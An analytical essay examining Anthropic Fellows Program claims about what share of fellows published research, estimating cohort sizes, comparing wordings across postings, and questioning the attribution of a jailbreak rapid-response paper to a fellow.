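In January Anthropic extended the claim to "our previous cohorts", but it was almost certainly still based on the pilot alone. The second cohort had started in October 2025 at the earliest, and fellows who got the four-month extension would have stayed until about April, so the pilot was probably the only cohort to have finished. Anthropic still used that wording in the posting on 23 March 2026, but by 11 April it had changed the posting to claim the 80% for only "one of our earlier cohorts".

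The newest figure dates from 28 August 2026 or later, because the program page lists TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published that day. The page gives 18 October as the deadline for the next cohort, so Anthropic probably wrote the page between those dates.

Anthropic's posting for the January 2027 cohort still gave the share who published in an earlier cohort as over 80%, so applicants could find either figure depending on which page they read. Both can be true, but the lower one is a better guide to an applicant's own chances, because the pilot was a small group whose members were due to get six months, not four.

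### From percentages to people

If exactly 200 fellows took part and exactly 65% of them published, 130 people published. Anthropic has not published the size of the pilot cohort, but it planned for 10 to 15 fellows. If there were 12 and 80% of them published, that would be about 10 people, leaving 120 published fellows among the other 188, or about 64%.

The later share barely depends on the guess about the pilot's size, because the pilot was too small to raise the overall figure by much. The later share comes to about 64% whether the pilot had 10 fellows or 15, and it would fall only to 63% if all 12 assumed pilot fellows had published.

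Anthropic gave only minimums, which creates a bigger uncertainty. "More than 200" could mean 220, and "over 65%" could mean 69%. In that case, about 152 fellows would have published, and the share for later cohorts would be 68%. Anthropic would presumably have written "over 70%" if it could, so the share for later cohorts is probably between 60% and 70%.

Chance may explain part of the pilot's lead. In a group of 12, each fellow changes the rate by about eight percentage points, so 10 published fellows make 83% and nine make 75%. If each pilot fellow had independently had the later fellows' 64% chance of publishing, 10 or more of the 12 would still have published about one time in seven. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because fellows who share a project tend to succeed or fail together.

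### What counts as publishing

The older wording, "produced papers", could include drafts that were never published. The newer wording, "published work", excludes those drafts but may include blog posts, datasets and software, and it is hard to guess which change affects more fellows. Anthropic's examples of published work include Petri and the circuit-tracing project, both best known as software.

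Neither wording mentions a fellow's place in the author list, although the pilot's stated goal was for every fellow to produce a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. The paper by Gema and colleagues on longer reasoning had six fellows among its authors and came out in July 2025, when only pilot fellows had started. In its January posting, Anthropic also names two fellows on each of two other projects from about that time: Alex Cloud and Minh Le on subliminal learning (the owl study), and Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski on circuit tracing. These three projects involved ten fellows, enough to put a cohort of 12 over 80%. If only first authors counted, at most five of the ten would qualify through these projects, and only if each pair shared first authorship.

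The 130 published fellows may therefore have written far fewer than 130 papers, and a paper's lead author and the fifth of six authors count equally toward the share.

Anthropic also doesn't explain whom it includes in the total. On a plain reading, the 200 fellows who "have participated" include current fellows, most of whom would not have published yet. The company gives no cutoff for papers that come out after a fellow leaves, but it presumably counts them, since peer review alone can take longer than the fellowship.

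MATS, the other research fellowship that shares mentors with Anthropic, gives no equivalent percentage. On its *Anthropic* page, which describes a group of projects under Anthropic mentors, MATS writes that fellows "frequently" get further funding and mentoring to finish their research, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper." First or co-first authorship is a stricter standard than Anthropic now uses, but the sentence seems to describe only the fellows who receive the extra support.

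### Possible reasons for the lower share

The simplest explanation is that many fellows had not yet had time to publish. Anthropic reported on the pilot in December 2025, almost three months after its scheduled end. The cohort that started on 20 July 2026 was due to finish around 20 November, after the deadline on the page with the 65% figure. Fellows who began in May were only just finishing.

A fairly small number of fellows who had not yet finished could account for the whole drop. If 38 of the 200 were still working and had published nothing, the 130 who had published would make up 80% of the remaining 162. The July cohort could easily have had that many fellows. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025) reports about 32 places in the October 2025 cohort. If Anthropic filled them and the pilot had 12 fellows, at least 156 people joined later, which suggests cohorts of around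 50 in 2026.

But the rewording in the spring suggests that the share had already fallen. If the second cohort had also passed 80%, Anthropic would have had little reason to narrow its claim from "our previous cohorts" to "one of our earlier cohorts". The reported share of fellows in previous cohorts who had received a full-time job offer also changed, from over 40% in the March posting to "25-50%" in the April one. The range implies that Anthropic had compared cohorts and found real differences. Still, the second cohort's extended fellows were only just finishing in April, so some of their papers may have come out later.

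Anthropic also guaranteed that cohort only about two months, the shortest guarantee of any cohort. Fellows who got no extension may have had less promising projects, so comparing them with the pilot cohort could exaggerate the effect of having less time.

Larger cohorts could lower the share if mentors had less time for each fellow. Anthropic named 15 potential mentors in its mid-2025 posting, 15 in January 2026, and 13 for the safety workstream in April, while the program grew a great deal. But the lists are incomplete, and one mentor can supervise a single fellow or a team of six, so the ratio of fellows to mentors is unknown.

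The new workstreams can't have had much effect on the share yet. The two engineering tracks may well produce fewer papers, but their first fellows started in July and had not finished when Anthropic published the new figure. They could have lowered the share only if Anthropic included unfinished fellows in the total. Any real effect would appear in 2027.

Anthropic could settle most of this with a short table showing how many fellows each cohort had and how many of them had published a paper by six months after the cohort ended. Checking some of the explanations would require more detail.

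| Possible reason | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Delay before publication | Cohorts have similar shares six months after they end |
| Larger cohorts | The share falls as the number of fellows per mentor rises |
| Shorter fellowships | Fellows on similar projects publish less often when they have less time |
| New workstreams | Engineering fellows publish less often than safety fellows in the same cohort |
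| A changed measure | The gap shrinks when one definition applies to every cohort |

Without those numbers, delay is the most likely main cause, because the total probably includes some fellows who hadn't finished, and a few would be enough to produce the drop. The spring rewording is a reason to think delay isn't the only cause.

### Counting posts on the Alignment Science Blog

One way to check the share is to count the posts on the blog that Anthropic recommends as a full list of fellows' projects. On 9 August 2026, its index had 37 research posts dated from July 2025 to July 2026, excluding the call for fellowship applications. Counting from April 2025, soon after the pilot began, brings the total to 45.

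Some of these posts are plainly the company's own work, such as its report on the risk of sabotage by its models and its joint evaluation with OpenAI. Others, such as SLEIGHT-Bench, are fellows' projects. The posts aren't labelled by type, so the total can't be used to check the published share.

The index isn't a full list either. In its November 2026 call for the Residency, Anthropic credits past fellows with persona vectors, a method of finding patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The index has no entry for that work or for the paper by Jiralerspong and Bricken.

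A rough estimate shows how much may be missing. Seven projects with named fellows had come out by the end of August 2026: the longer-reasoning paper (six fellows), AuditBench (five), subliminal learning, circuit tracing and smart contracts (at least two each), and TASTE and the Jiralerspong paper (one each). That makes 19 people, or 2.7 per project. At that rate, 130 published fellows would need about 48 projects. Without the team of six, the average falls to 2.2 and the number of projects needed rises to about 60.

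Both estimates would exceed the 45 posts on the index even if fellows had written all of them. The estimates are rough, because seven well-known projects are not a representative sample and the typical team may be larger. But if the 65% figure is right, a good part of the fellows' work has probably appeared outside the blog. This is plausible because four of the seven projects (smart contracts, circuit tracing, TASTE and the Jiralerspong paper) are missing from the August index, though TASTE is missing only because it came out too late.

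A reader could search arXiv and all of Anthropic's blogs for authors who list the program, but this would give only a minimum number of fellows who have published. Some fellows list only a university, and others may have released software without a paper, so a low count would not refute Anthropic's figure. Calculating the share also requires the total number of fellows, and Anthropic has published neither a list of participants nor the size of each cohort. For now, Anthropic's own count is the only source for the share.

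### The rapid-response paper

The jailbreak-blocking method that Anthropic credits to a fellow very probably came from someone who was never in the program. Anthropic calls the method a key part of its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, a set of stricter protections for models that might help someone make dangerous weapons. According to the program page, the method came a year before the smart-contract project, which puts it in late 2024, before there were any fellows.

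*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) presented the same kind of method that November, and both descriptions contain the phrase "after observing only a handful of attacks".

Alwin Peng, the first author, already listed Anthropic as an affiliation in that paper. According to a footnote, the work began during MATS, and MATS lists the paper as the work of its own fellow. By February 2025, weeks before the pilot was due to start, Peng was on Anthropic's new Safeguards Research Team. Peng later helped mentor the fellows on the smart-contract project.

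Most likely, someone at Anthropic remembered Peng as a fellow but had the wrong program in mind. It is also possible that a real fellow later adapted the method for ASL-3 and the page has the date wrong, but the blog's index lists no such project.

Anthropic counts fellows only "since early 2025", which should exclude Peng. Including Peng by mistake would barely change either share. If 130 of 200 fellows had published, removing one of the 130 would leave 129 of 199, still about 65%. In a pilot of 12 with 10 published, it would leave 9 of 11, or 82% instead of 83%.
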